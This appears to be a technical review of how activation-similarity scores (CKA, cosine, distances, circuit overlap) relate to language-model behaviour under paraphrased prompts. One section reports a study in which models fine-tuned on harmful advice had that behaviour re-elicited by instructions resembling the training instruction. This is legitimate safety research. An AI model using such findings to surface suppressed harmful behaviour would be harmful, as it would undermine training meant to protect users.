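Two wordings given to one model share the same output vectors, so if both give exactly the same probability to every token, their final activations must be identical. This is because the output vectors for tens of thousands of tokens normally span all of the activation's few thousand dimensions. Nearly equal probabilities are still weak evidence that the activations are similar. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 for the same answer have a KL divergence of just 0.0014, but the log-odds, which are linear in the activation, differ by 2.3. Comparing log probabilities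 over many tokens would reveal more than comparing answers. Nielsen and colleagues construct a distance based on log probabilities that limits how much the final activations can differ, although the limit was too loose to be informative for their image classifiers.

### Testing scores against behaviour

These proofs show that such cases are possible, but not how common they are. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how well scores track behaviour in trained networks. They proposed that a score should be sensitive to changes that affect behaviour and unaffected by changes that don't.

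In one test, researchers deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, which has 768, starting with the smallest. At each stage, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews using the remaining components. They counted a change as detectable once its measured size exceeded the measured difference between two BERT models trained from different random weights. They tested CKA, Procrustes and PWCCA, which is a weighted average of the correlations between the best-matching directions in two sets of activations.

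| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier's accuracy started at 80%, with chance at 50%. By the time CKA registered a change, only about 23 components remained and the classifier had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance. PWCCA was more sensitive, but it also reacted strongly to differences in random starting weights. Its similarity score for layer 7 across two BERT models was lower than its score for layer 7 and any other layer within the same model.

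Deleting the largest component has the opposite effect. When some components are deleted, the CKA between the original and reduced sets is

CKA = √(Σ λᵢ² over the remaining components / Σ λᵢ² over all components)

where λᵢ is the variance of component i. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a test on artificial activations in which the standard deviation of the i-th component is proportional to 1/i. Removing only the first component lowered CKA from 1 to 0.27. According to the formula, removing every component except the first would leave it at about 0.96. If a later layer ignored the first component and used the rest, CKA would be low when behaviour was unchanged and high when the information behind it was gone.

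Ding and colleagues also tested whether larger differences in activations go with larger differences in accuracy. In each set of language models or layers, they chose the most accurate one as the reference. They then measured how much each of the others differed from the reference in activations and in accuracy, and computed the rank correlation between the two differences.

| What varied | Measure of behaviour | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
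|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights | classifier accuracy on film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | classifier accuracy on film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Randomness in fine-tuning | accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Randomness in pretraining and fine-tuning | accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
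| Randomness in pretraining and fine-tuning | accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

All three scores did well when the comparison included different layers, which differ in many ways at once, but poorly when models differed only through randomness in both stages of training. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied too little in the last two tests, whereas it ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on the sentence pairs with misleading overlap. Comparing two wordings at the same layer of one model is probably more like the harder cases than like comparing layers.

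*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark with 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and six tests. Two compare similarity with differences in accuracy or output, three test whether a measure can group models by how they were trained, and the last tests whether similarity falls as layers get farther apart. Across all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs.

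CKA ranked first but did not track behaviour closely. For BERT models trained to classify film reviews, it had almost no correlation with differences in accuracy (−0.06). Its correlation with differences in output probabilities was 0.48, slightly below the 0.54 and 0.56 of two measures based on nearest neighbours. RSA's correlations were −0.23 for accuracy and 0.44 for output probabilities. The gap between the two results makes sense because two models can have the same accuracy while making mistakes on different reviews. The models also differed only in their random seeds, which may have left little variation in accuracy to predict.

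CKA was also poor at distinguishing BERT models that relied to different degrees on an artificial clue in the training data. It scored 0.38, where 1 is perfect separation, while the best measures scored 0.64. By contrast, its correlation with the distance between layers was 0.96. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a measure for the specific property they want to detect. Bo and colleagues found that CKA and Procrustes tracked behaviour comparatively well in vision models.

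These benchmarks compare different models on the same inputs. They don't provide a similarity score above which we can expect one model to give the same answer to two wordings of a prompt. Similarity can even rise as behaviour gets worse. The distilled student's activations moved closer to its teacher's while the student's mathematics score collapsed.

### Ambiguous words in late layers

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the cosine distance between activations with the next-word predictions decoded from them. They put words such as "bank" and "mouse" in two sentences, using the word in a different sense in each, and measured the distance between the word's two activations at every layer. They also multiplied each activation by the model's output matrix (the logit lens) to see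 which next word the model would predict from that layer.

In another experiment, they took the word's activation at one layer in one sentence, patched it into the other sentence, and counted how many of the model's top ten predictions then matched those for the source sentence. The table shows results for words with unrelated senses, averaged over groups of layers. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models.

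| Model | Cosine distance: early, middle, late | Matching predictions after the swap: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 78%, 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 31%, 76%, 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 24%, 68%, 95% |

The cosine distance between the activations was largest in the middle layers and shrank in the late ones, where the predictions diverged most. In GPT-2, the KL divergence between the predictions rose from 2.1 in early layers to 10.7 in middle layers and 16.5 in late layers. Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers preserve the distinction between senses in a form that cosine distance captures poorly.

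The data support a weaker conclusion, because a late cosine distance of 0.48 in Llama is not close to convergence. In the same model, the distance was only 0.19 for a control that compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The control distance also fell between the middle and late layers, from 0.22 to 0.19. The ambiguous words were about 2.5 times as far apart as the control words in both groups of layers. Much of the apparent convergence could therefore be a general change in geometry. Scott and colleagues did not subtract a baseline for unrelated words. They argue that anisotropy in such models peaks in the middle layers and would therefore hide separation there, but the control distances in Llama were largest in the middle layers.

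Part of the rise in KL divergence could also come simply from activations getting longer, as they usually do with depth. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the activations directly by the output matrix, without normalizing them first, so their length affects the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of one next word over another are 1 in the first sentence and −1 in the second, which gives a divergence of 0.46. Multiplying both activations by ten changes the log-odds to 10 and −10 and raises the divergence to about 10, but the cosine stays the same.

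The late swaps are weak evidence too. If a researcher reads the prediction at the token whose activation was replaced, a swap after the last layer transfers the entire output whatever the activation contains. A swap a few layers earlier leaves little computation that could change the result. Scott and colleagues seem to have read the predictions at the swapped token, because the transfer was nearly complete and late layers have little opportunity to pass a change on to later tokens. The 68% to 78% transfer in the middle layers is more informative. The early figures may show no transfer, because sentence pairs could share up to 40% of their top ten predictions before any swap.

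Some of the sentences also can't show whether the model's activations distinguish a word's senses. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to and including "pen", so a causal model has the same activation for that word in both. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the model processes "bank" before it reaches "river". Differences at such words reflect the preceding text, not the sense. A better control would use the word in the same sense in two sentences that differ just as much.

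Scott and colleagues found a sharper contrast, though only in one model, when they ablated one layer at a time by setting its activations to zero. They measured how far the two contexts still differed in later layers. In Llama, ablation reduced cosine distance by about 4% to 14% but KL divergence by 95% to 100%. In GPT-2 and Qwen, ablating early layers largely removed both differences. However, Llama's KL values were infinite in some late layers, which makes a percentage reduction hard to interpret.

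### High CKA on problems that models get wrong

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the activations of language models on problems that the models solved or failed. They used 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 800 problems divided equally among mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They computed linear CKA on activations at the last prompt token and averaged it over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models, keeping the two largest for a separate check.

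CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 hard problems (solved by at most four of the 14 models) and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones (solved by at least ten). The two largest models showed a similar gap, 0.901 against 0.839. Model pairs also had a higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906). Usama and Chang conclude that models share a way of processing inputs but not a way of reasoning.

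Subset size explains little of the gap in CKA between hard and easy problems. If the participation ratio is 100 in both subsets, the chance level of CKA is 0.33 for the 201 hard problems and 0.31 for the 224 easy ones. Using only 201 easy problems would raise their CKA from 0.830 to about 0.836. The chance level could explain the whole gap only if the participation ratio were about 280 on the hard problems. Size does matter for the five problems that every model solved, where CKA was 0.912, because the chance level with five items can be close to 1.

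The mix of domains is a more plausible explanation. Within each domain, the difference between hard and easy problems was:

| Domain | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy problems |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Everyday situations | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

These differences average only 0.02, compared with 0.067 for the pooled problems. The hard and easy subsets probably contain different proportions of each domain, and the contrast between, say, a mathematics problem and a multiple-choice science question can dominate CKA. The differences within domains are also uncertain, because each domain has only 200 problems split across difficulty levels, and the chance level varies with subset size. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is an exception because it has fewer correct methods, which would make successful models more alike, but they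 acknowledge that they devised this explanation after seeing the result.

Outliers could affect the CKA scores, but they probably don't explain the whole pattern. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which a few extreme items can hardly change, was also higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584). The paper gives these figures for five neighbours in one place and ten in another, so the check needs repeating. A different mix of domains among the hard problems could also raise the overlap.

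Usama and Chang attribute the gap to attention. They report that attention spreads more evenly over the tokens of hard problems, which would limit how much models can differ. But attention can also spread further in a longer prompt, so testing this explanation requires comparing hard and easy problems of equal length.

Untrained models are a more useful baseline. On the same 800 problems, models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Untrained models can't solve the problems, so their similarity must come from the prompts and the architecture. A CKA of 0.83 or 0.90 between trained models is therefore not enough on its own to show shared understanding.

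Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.000 before the first layer, which they attribute to the models' different vocabularies. A more likely reason is that all prompts end in the same token. Each model's last-token vectors are then identical across prompts before the first layer, and centering turns them into zeros.

They also found that CKA was 0.875 in layers before the point where a linear classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in layers after it. This fits the idea that models process inputs similarly but prepare their answers differently, though the low score could also reflect a few large directions that differ between models.

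The remaining experiments tested whether shared information affects the answers. A linear classifier trained to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly was 66% accurate when applied to another model. That is only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome, which would have been 62.9% accurate. Even this gain may come from detecting the question's domain, since some domains are harder than others for every model.

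Usama and Chang then removed the directions that best predicted correctness and counted how many answers changed. Only 1.5% did, but this test used the five problems that all models had solved. When they used problems that at least ten models had solved, an average of 5.5% of answers changed, with a range of 3% to 7% across eight models. They conclude that the models encode correctness without using it.

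That conclusion doesn't extend to everything the models share. A direction that predicts success may represent how difficult or familiar a question looks, so removing it may not change the answer. The directions that encode the question's content, which probably contribute much more to CKA, stayed in place. When Usama and Chang instead switched off the most influential attention head in each of six models, between 20% and 63% of answers changed. Switching off a head disrupts much more than information about correctness, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

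### A case in which cosine predicted behaviour

Similarity scores can still be useful predictors. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* tests cosine similarity on models trained with inoculation prompting, in which the training examples pair an unwanted behaviour with an instruction that asks for it. The trained model tends to show the behaviour less when the instruction is absent, but other instructions can bring it back.

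The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on harmful advice, using an instruction that told the model it was malicious and evil. Without any instruction, the smaller model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time. The training instruction raised this to 48.1%. Across 18 instructions, they compared the rate of harmful answers with the cosine similarity between the activation each instruction produced at the last prompt token and the average activation there over the training examples. They repeated the experiment with 20 instructions and a harmless behaviour, writing answers in capital letters.

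The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the rate of the behaviour. The text measure is the cosine similarity between a separate embedding model's vectors for the two instructions.

| Behaviour and model | Activation cosine | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

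Several features of the design made cosine informative. The researchers compared many instructions on the same questions, at the same layer and token of the same model, so they could rely on the order of the cosines and ignore their absolute values. The reference was the state in which the model had learned the behaviour, and the behaviour varied widely between instructions. Most importantly, the researchers measured cosine on one set of questions and behaviour on another, which shows that the relationship did not depend on particular questions.

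The researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation, which can inflate the result, but they appear to have chosen it using a held-out set of instructions. Even if they did not, the best of 28 unrelated layers would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with 18 instructions. Text similarity performs poorly for capital letters partly because of how the instructions are worded. "Do not write in uppercase" has a similar topic to the training instruction but the opposite meaning, while "Write like a royal herald" shares almost no words with the training instruction but may suggest capitals.

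The evidence is correlational and covers one model family and two behaviours. The instruction may change both the activation and the answer without the measured similarity playing any part. Cosine still predicted behaviour well in this setting. Using it the same way for paraphrases would require showing that lower cosines predict changed answers on new questions, and do so better than differences in wording.

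## What studies of paraphrased prompts have measured inside models

Two studies from 2026 measured different quantities, so their findings about whether paraphrases converge can both be correct even though they seem to disagree. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, report that prompts with the same meaning move apart inside language models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the activations of two wordings grows from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Acevedo and colleagues report that sentences and their paraphrases look dissimilar in the early layers of DeepSeek-V3 and similar in the central ones.

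### Distance can grow while the angle shrinks

If two activations have the same length ‖h‖ and form an angle θ, the distance between them is 2‖h‖ sin(θ/2). Activations usually get longer with depth. Suppose the lengths grow from 1 to 100 between an early and a late layer, while the angle narrows from 60 to 20 degrees:

| | Length | Angle | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 1 | 60° | 1 | 0.50 |
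| Late layer | 100 | 20° | 35 | 0.94 |

The distance grows 35-fold although the activations end up pointing in much more similar directions. Dividing each activation by its length first would make the distance fall from 1 to 0.35 as the cosine rises.

Liu and Chu's figure of 70 can't come from normalized activations, since two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. The distance alone also puts almost no limit on the angle between the activations. If both have length 50, a distance of 70 means a cosine of 0.02, and if both have length 200, it means 0.94. The starting value is no more informative, because any two prompts that end in the same token have the same last-token activation before the first layer. The distance between them starts at zero and can only grow from there.

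They contrast this growth with ResNet-101, an image classifier in which pictures of the same class moved closer together through the first three of its four stages. However, they normalized the activations only for ResNet-101. Their conclusion that language models lack the clustering found in smaller networks therefore rests on comparing a distance that depends on the length of the activation vectors with one that doesn't.

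The two studies of language models also differ in most other respects:

| | Study reporting a growing distance | Study reporting rising similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Models | eleven, with up to 4 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), with checks on smaller models |
| Texts | mostly multiple-choice questions, each in 12 templates | about 2,000 statements of 6 to 10 words, with loose paraphrases |
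| Position | apparently the last token | the last three tokens, averaged or joined |
| Score | Euclidean distance | whether nearest neighbours correspond, after normalizing lengths |
| Comparison with unrelated texts | none | randomly paired sentences, which score 0 |

The first column's missing comparison, the distance between different questions in the same template, matters as much as the missing normalization. Two wordings 70 apart in the last layer are relatively close if two different questions are 200 apart, but if different questions are only 40 apart, the template has more influence on the activation than the question does.

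### From distance to a change in output

Liu and Chu use the distance to explain why rewording a prompt changes the output. Let h₀ and h₁ be the activations for two wordings, and let g be the gradient of the correct answer's log probability at h₀, which describes how fast the log probability changes as the activation moves in each direction. Treating the log probability as linear near h₀ gives

change in log probability ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

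A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so to first order

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖h₁ − h₀‖

This bound is informative when it is small. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the distance is 1, the log probability can change by at most 0.1, which is about 10% of the probability. At a distance of 70, the limit is 7, or a factor of about 1,100 in the probability, which rules out very little. The actual change can be much smaller than the limit. Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 coordinates per activation, so a difference in a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient, and the log probability would change by about 0.13 instead of 7.

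The linear approximation is also doubtful when the distance is comparable to the length of the activations. It can predict impossible changes, since an answer with a probability of 0.5 can gain at most 0.69 in log probability. The dot product g · (h₁ − h₀) would require no more information than the bound, and it would account for the direction of the difference.

The bound has one advantage over the distance alone. Multiplying an activation by 100 just before the model's final normalization leaves the output unchanged and divides the gradient by 100. Growth in length therefore raises the distance and lowers the gradient, and the two effects cancel in the product. Liu and Chu found that gradients fell and distances grew with depth, as expected from longer activations, but the product also rose in all eleven models, which length alone doesn't explain. The activations for different wordings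 may separate in direction, or the last token's activation may affect the output more in later layers, because in early layers much of the information that determines the answer is still at other tokens.

They also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often rewording changes whether a model is right. For each question, the score is the fraction of template pairs in which the model is right with one template and wrong with the other. A model that is right with 9 of 12 templates scores 27/66, or 0.41, on that question. Within each model family, a higher average bound went with a higher score. But each family contains only two or three models of different sizes, so size could account for both.

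The templates end in different ways, which complicates the interpretation. Some end in "Answer:", some in the text of the last option, and some in an instruction to reply with a letter. The next token is likely to be a letter after "Answer:" but may well be a line break after the last option. The probability of the correct letter can therefore change even if the model has identified the right answer in both cases. This may help explain why Liu and Chu also found that, in nine of the eleven models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did.

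Their comparison of different kinds of rewording uses distances at the same layer of the same model, so it avoids the problem of growing lengths. In most cases, typing errors moved the activation farthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. But the paraphrases only replaced one to three words with equivalents chosen by another language model, a much smaller change than turning "What is the highest mountain in France?" into "Name the tallest French peak". The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether replacing a word in the template or rearranging the template has the larger effect.

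### Setting the distance to zero

Liu and Chu used activation patching to test whether the distance causes the change in output. At a chosen layer, they replaced the first wording's activation with the second's, making the distance at that layer zero. They then measured how much the log probability of the correct answer still differed from its value under the second wording. The table gives averages for Qwen1.5-4B on a set of science questions.

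| Where they replaced the activation | Remaining difference in log probability | As a factor in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference shrank in all eleven models and four multiple-choice datasets, more so at deeper layers. Some of that trend is unavoidable, because swapping activations at a late layer transfers most of the output regardless of what the activation contains.

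The experiment shows that the activation at this position carries part of what makes the two wordings produce different outputs. The distance between the activations may not be the reason, because the replacement removes the entire difference, including its direction. Moving the activation equally far in a random direction would help separate the effects of distance and direction, as would removing only the component of the difference along the gradient, which might be very short.

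The remaining differences in log probability, which ranged from 0.73 to 1.66, also violate the bound. When the two activations are equal, both the bound and the error of the linear approximation are zero. The differences remain because later attention blocks also use the activations at other tokens, which the replacement left unchanged. The next-token prediction depends on the last token's activation alone only after the last attention block, so a bound based on a single token can fail at any earlier layer.

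### Subtracting shared meaning and shared grammar

Acevedo and colleagues did not measure how far a sentence is from its paraphrase in their main comparison. They found each sentence's nearest neighbour among the original sentences, then looked up how near the corresponding two paraphrases were to each other. If that neighbour's paraphrase is also the nearest one, its rank is 1. They averaged these ranks, repeated the calculation starting from the paraphrases, and computed

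similarity = 1 − (average rank in one direction + average rank in the other) / N

where N is the number of sentences. The scale is lenient at the upper end. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.8 means that the neighbour's counterpart is, on average, only the 200th nearest.

This score therefore supports a claim about relations among sentences. For DeepSeek-V3, the score for paraphrases was low in early layers, high in middle layers and lower at the last layer. Adding the same shift to all activations does not change the score, and the researchers clipped extreme values before calculating it, so neither a shared mean nor a massive activation is likely to explain the rise.

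The choice of tokens may partly explain the rise, though. One of their pairs is "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". The last three words of each, "observe the rules" and "followed with care", share no words. In later layers, attention can bring information about "rules" to the end of the second sentence as well. Some of the rise could therefore come from information about individual words spreading to later positions, before the model has combined the words into a meaning.

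Translations provide evidence that shared English words are not the whole explanation. Similarity between English sentences and their translations followed much the same pattern across layers. Acevedo and colleagues also used translations to estimate the part of an activation that represents a sentence's meaning. They averaged its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish to get a vector t, and removed the component of the English activation x along it:

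x − (x · t / ‖t‖²) t

The researchers estimated grammar by averaging the activations of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as pronoun, verb and noun. Subtracting the component along the meaning average greatly reduced the similarity between paraphrases in the central layers. Doing the same with the average for an unrelated sentence had a smaller effect. This control matters because every such average also contains whatever all activations have in common.

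Two more tests used the same subtractions. In one, a linear classifier identified a sentence's grammatical pattern. In the other, the researchers ranked all the paraphrases by their cosine similarity to a sentence and checked whether the right one was in the top three. The table shows the best result from any layer.

| Component removed | Grammatical pattern identified | Right paraphrase in top three |
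|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| The sentence's own meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| Another sentence's meaning average | 85% | 83% |
| Its own grammar average | 10% | 90% |
| Another pattern's grammar average | 81% | 85% |

The 85% success rate for paraphrases is direct evidence that sentences lie near their own paraphrases, since random guessing would succeed well under 1% of the time. The rate was still 66% after the subtraction, so the average of six translations captures only some of what paraphrases share. Removing grammar moved the two measures of similarity in opposite directions, lowering the neighbour score for paraphrases but slightly raising the success rate in the ranking test.

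These sentences are statements on varied subjects, and most of the wrong candidates differ in topic as well as meaning. The set has no near misses such as "The rules must be observed with care" against "The rules must be ignored with care". The researchers excluded pairs with a word overlap of 0.65 or more, which limits how much shared words contribute but doesn't measure it. They also didn't test whether changing the activations alters what the model writes.

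### Changes in spacing and names

*TokDrift* found a similar rise in the middle layers for computer programs. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the cosine similarity between original and rewritten code was almost 0 at the input, where the two versions have different tokens. It rose in the middle layers, stayed high there for most kinds of rewriting, and fell again at the last layer. The main analysis didn't compare these values with the similarity between unrelated pieces of code, so part of the rise could come from anisotropy.

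Two changes kept the similarity low even in the middle layers: putting a space inside an empty pair of parentheses, and putting a space between a closing parenthesis and a full stop. The paper suggests that the model treats the two versions as different in meaning, and links this to the changes' effect on its answers. The first change was among the most disruptive on average across nine models, but the second isn't on the paper's list of the most disruptive changes. Both spaced forms are clearly rare, though. On GitHub, each is less than 0.2% as common as the usual form, the lowest ratios of any change for which the paper gives counts. Low similarity may therefore indicate that the model has rarely encountered the form.

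The study measured behaviour by how often a rewrite changed a result from correct to incorrect or the reverse. For the same 32-billion-parameter model, this happened in 6.09% of cases overall. Renaming variables changed the result in 10.57% of cases when the new name broke into different word fragments, and in 6.58% when it didn't. Comparing accuracy alone would hide most of these changes, because gains and losses largely cancel. The paper compares similarity and behaviour only by type of rewrite, so it doesn't establish whether the programs with the lowest similarity were the ones whose results changed.

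### Maps fitted on one wording and tested on another

Another approach tests whether a description of how one wording changes the activations also holds for another wording. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,920 short stories, each with two questions: "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" At every layer, they fitted maps that turn the last-token activation under the topic question into the one under the emotion question. The simplest map adds the same vector for every story. More flexible ones also rotate and stretch the activations, or pass them through a small neural network.

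They then fitted the maps again using three rewordings of the emotion question, and tested them on new stories against the activations for the original wording. If a is a story's activation under the topic question, b its activation under the original emotion question and f the map, the score is

R² = 1 − Σ‖b − f(a)‖² / Σ‖b − a‖²

A score of 1 means the map predicts the target perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than leaving the activation unchanged. Maps fitted on a rewording scored nearly as high as maps fitted on the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that also takes images, the prompts were questions about the scene and artistic style of pictures, and the two kinds of map had comparable scores only in deeper layers.

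For the simplest map, the loss from using a rewording equals, apart from sampling error, the squared distance between the average activations for the two wordings, divided by the average squared distance between the topic and emotion activations. If the two wordings' averages are 10 apart and the topic and emotion activations are typically 50 apart, the loss is 100/2,500, or 0.04. A small loss means that two wordings of the emotion question are much closer together, on average over the stories, than the emotion question is to the topic question. Liu and Chu's distances lack this comparison with a different question. Because the loss is a ratio, it also doesn't change if all the activations grow longer by the same factor. The earliest layers can be an exception because the activations for different questions are very close together there, so even a small effect of wording raises the loss considerably.

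The evidence covers only one different question for each model. Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared the rewordings with a ceiling, the score of a map fitted on the original wording, but not with a floor, such as the score of a map fitted on a question about writing style. Without a floor, it isn't clear how much of a map's success is specific to emotion. Their paraphrase test measured only activations, but in a separate experiment they changed a model's answers by inserting mapped activations into it. LLaVA-OneVision switched from "yes" to "five" when they mapped a question about whether people were present to one about how many there were. Inserting activations from maps fitted on rewordings would test whether the wordings are interchangeable for later layers.

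### The same components under different wordings

A model can also use the same parts to process two prompts. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that rate text from 1 to 5. They first ran pairs of prompts that should receive different ratings. For each connection between two components, they took the dot product of the gradient at the receiving component and the difference in the sending component's output between the two prompts. This is a first-order estimate like Liu and Chu's, but the dot product preserves direction. The connections with the highest estimates form the circuit for the task.

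The researchers then retraced the circuits with reworded prompts. The first rewording changed "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." The second also renamed the prompt's labels, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table gives the overlap (Jaccard similarity) with the original circuit for the top 200 connections.

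| Model and task | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed as well |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammaticality | 73.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of two sentences | 66.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one statement follows from another | 74.9% | 52.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammaticality | 55.0% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of two sentences | 54.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one statement follows from another | 53.5% | 44.4% |

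These percentages are easier to interpret than most similarity scores because the paper gives reference points for high and low overlap. Circuits traced on two separate halves of the data overlap by 65% to 80%, circuits for different rating tasks by 24% to 49%, and random sets of connections by at most 5%. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as using different data does. That fits Qwen, but Gemma's overlaps are below the 65% to 80% range. When labels are renamed, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:", three of the six circuits overlap with the original by no more than 49%, the maximum for circuits for different tasks. Such a small change in wording can therefore have a large effect on which connections matter.

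The overlap is higher for the components themselves, at 62% to 86% for the first rewording and 55% to 63% for the second. But a model can use the same components and still give a different answer, because those components can carry different values. The test compared circuits, not the ratings the models gave under each wording.

A model can give conflicting answers when asked to respond in different formats, even when the formats share much of the same circuit. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked for a yes-or-no judgement of the same pair. Feldhus and colleagues attribute such conflicts to late, format-specific components that act after a shared evaluation.

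### A correct count and a wrong answer

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) also locates an error late in the network. The task is to count how often "apple" appears in a list that contains it ten times. Replacing the spaces between words with commas changes Llama-3.2-3B's output from 14 to the correct 10, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 8 to 10. Llama-3.2-1B outputs 8 in both formats.

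Linear probes could predict the number of repetitions from the last token's activation throughout the network, including the layers where the wrong answer replaced the correct one. R² was above 0.99 in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B and 0.93 in the last. When Venkatesh translated each layer's activation into a predicted number, the leading number after layers 24 and 25 of 28 was 10, the correct answer, but the feed-forward block in layer 26 changed it back to 14. Zeroing the output of the block mainly responsible for the wrong answer changed that answer, which confirms that the block contributes to it.

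The probes are weaker evidence that the model has counted the words, because each extra repetition in their lists also makes the prompt one token longer. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the prompt's length. A ten-word list containing "apple" nine times and "banana" once would separate length from count. The 10 that appears at layers 24 and 25 is harder to explain by prompt length, because it comes from the model's own output matrix rather than a trained probe.

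Changing spaces to commas alters a prompt less than most paraphrases do, but it shows why similarity at one layer may not be enough. A model could represent the correct count at layer 25 for both versions of a prompt and still answer them differently, because a later block responds to the format. Cosine similarity at layer 25 might barely reflect the difference.

### Predicting which prompts are sensitive

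If a model's answer depends on irrelevant features of a prompt, it may be possible to detect this in its activations before it answers. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Confidence Without Cause* with 155 sets of four physics problems. The problems in each set differ in a detail that cannot affect the answer, which the researchers verified with a computer algebra system. In one set, the task is to find an object's kinetic energy, and the problems also mention the area of the laboratory floor. As the area increased from 10 to 80 m², Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gave the right answer, but the log probability of that answer fell by 1.03, making it about 2.8 times less likely.

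The researchers called a set sensitive if the log probability fell by at least 0.5 from the first version to any other. Half of the 140 sets they labelled for Qwen were sensitive, compared with 23% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most of the sets add irrelevant information, so their versions aren't paraphrases. The closest to paraphrases are the sets that express one quantity in equivalent units, such as 200 W, 0.2 kW and 200 J/s. All five labelled sets of this type were sensitive, with an average drop of 9.0. Five sets are too few for a reliable estimate, and changing the units in the question may also change the unit in which the model would answer. That would lower the probability of one fixed answer even if the model's answers were physically equivalent, much as the ending of a template can lower the probability of a letter.

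A linear probe predicted which sets were sensitive from Qwen's activations at layer 18 of 28, read at the last prompt token and averaged over the four versions. On sets left out of its training, its AUROC was 0.760 (chance is 0.5). A classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached 0.651. A predictor based on the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, which was not reliably different from the probe's score. Someone flagging unreliable prompts can therefore get most of the probe's benefit from next-token uncertainty, without access to activations.

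Mishra and colleagues then tested the probe on 15 sets that they built after training it. Ten used equivalent units and five added a distracting quantity. The probe's AUROC was 0.820 overall but only 0.667 to 0.688 within each type, so part of the overall score probably came from telling the two types apart.

They also switched off four attention heads at layer 16 in 20 strongly sensitive sets. On their scale, 0 means the drop in log probability stayed the same and 1 means it disappeared. The average was 1.87, compared with 0.021 for random changes of the same size. The heads clearly contribute to the sensitivity, but a value this far above 1 means that switching them off reversed the drop on average instead of making the model indifferent to the irrelevant detail.

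## Controls and causal tests for a claim that paraphrases converge

To support a claim of convergence, a study needs to compare paraphrases with prompts that have nearly the same wording but different meanings, and to test whether activations from one wording can replace those from another. None of these studies did both. The design below uses 500 questions, each worded in four ways. Its results are all invented to show how one would interpret them.

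### Choosing the pairs

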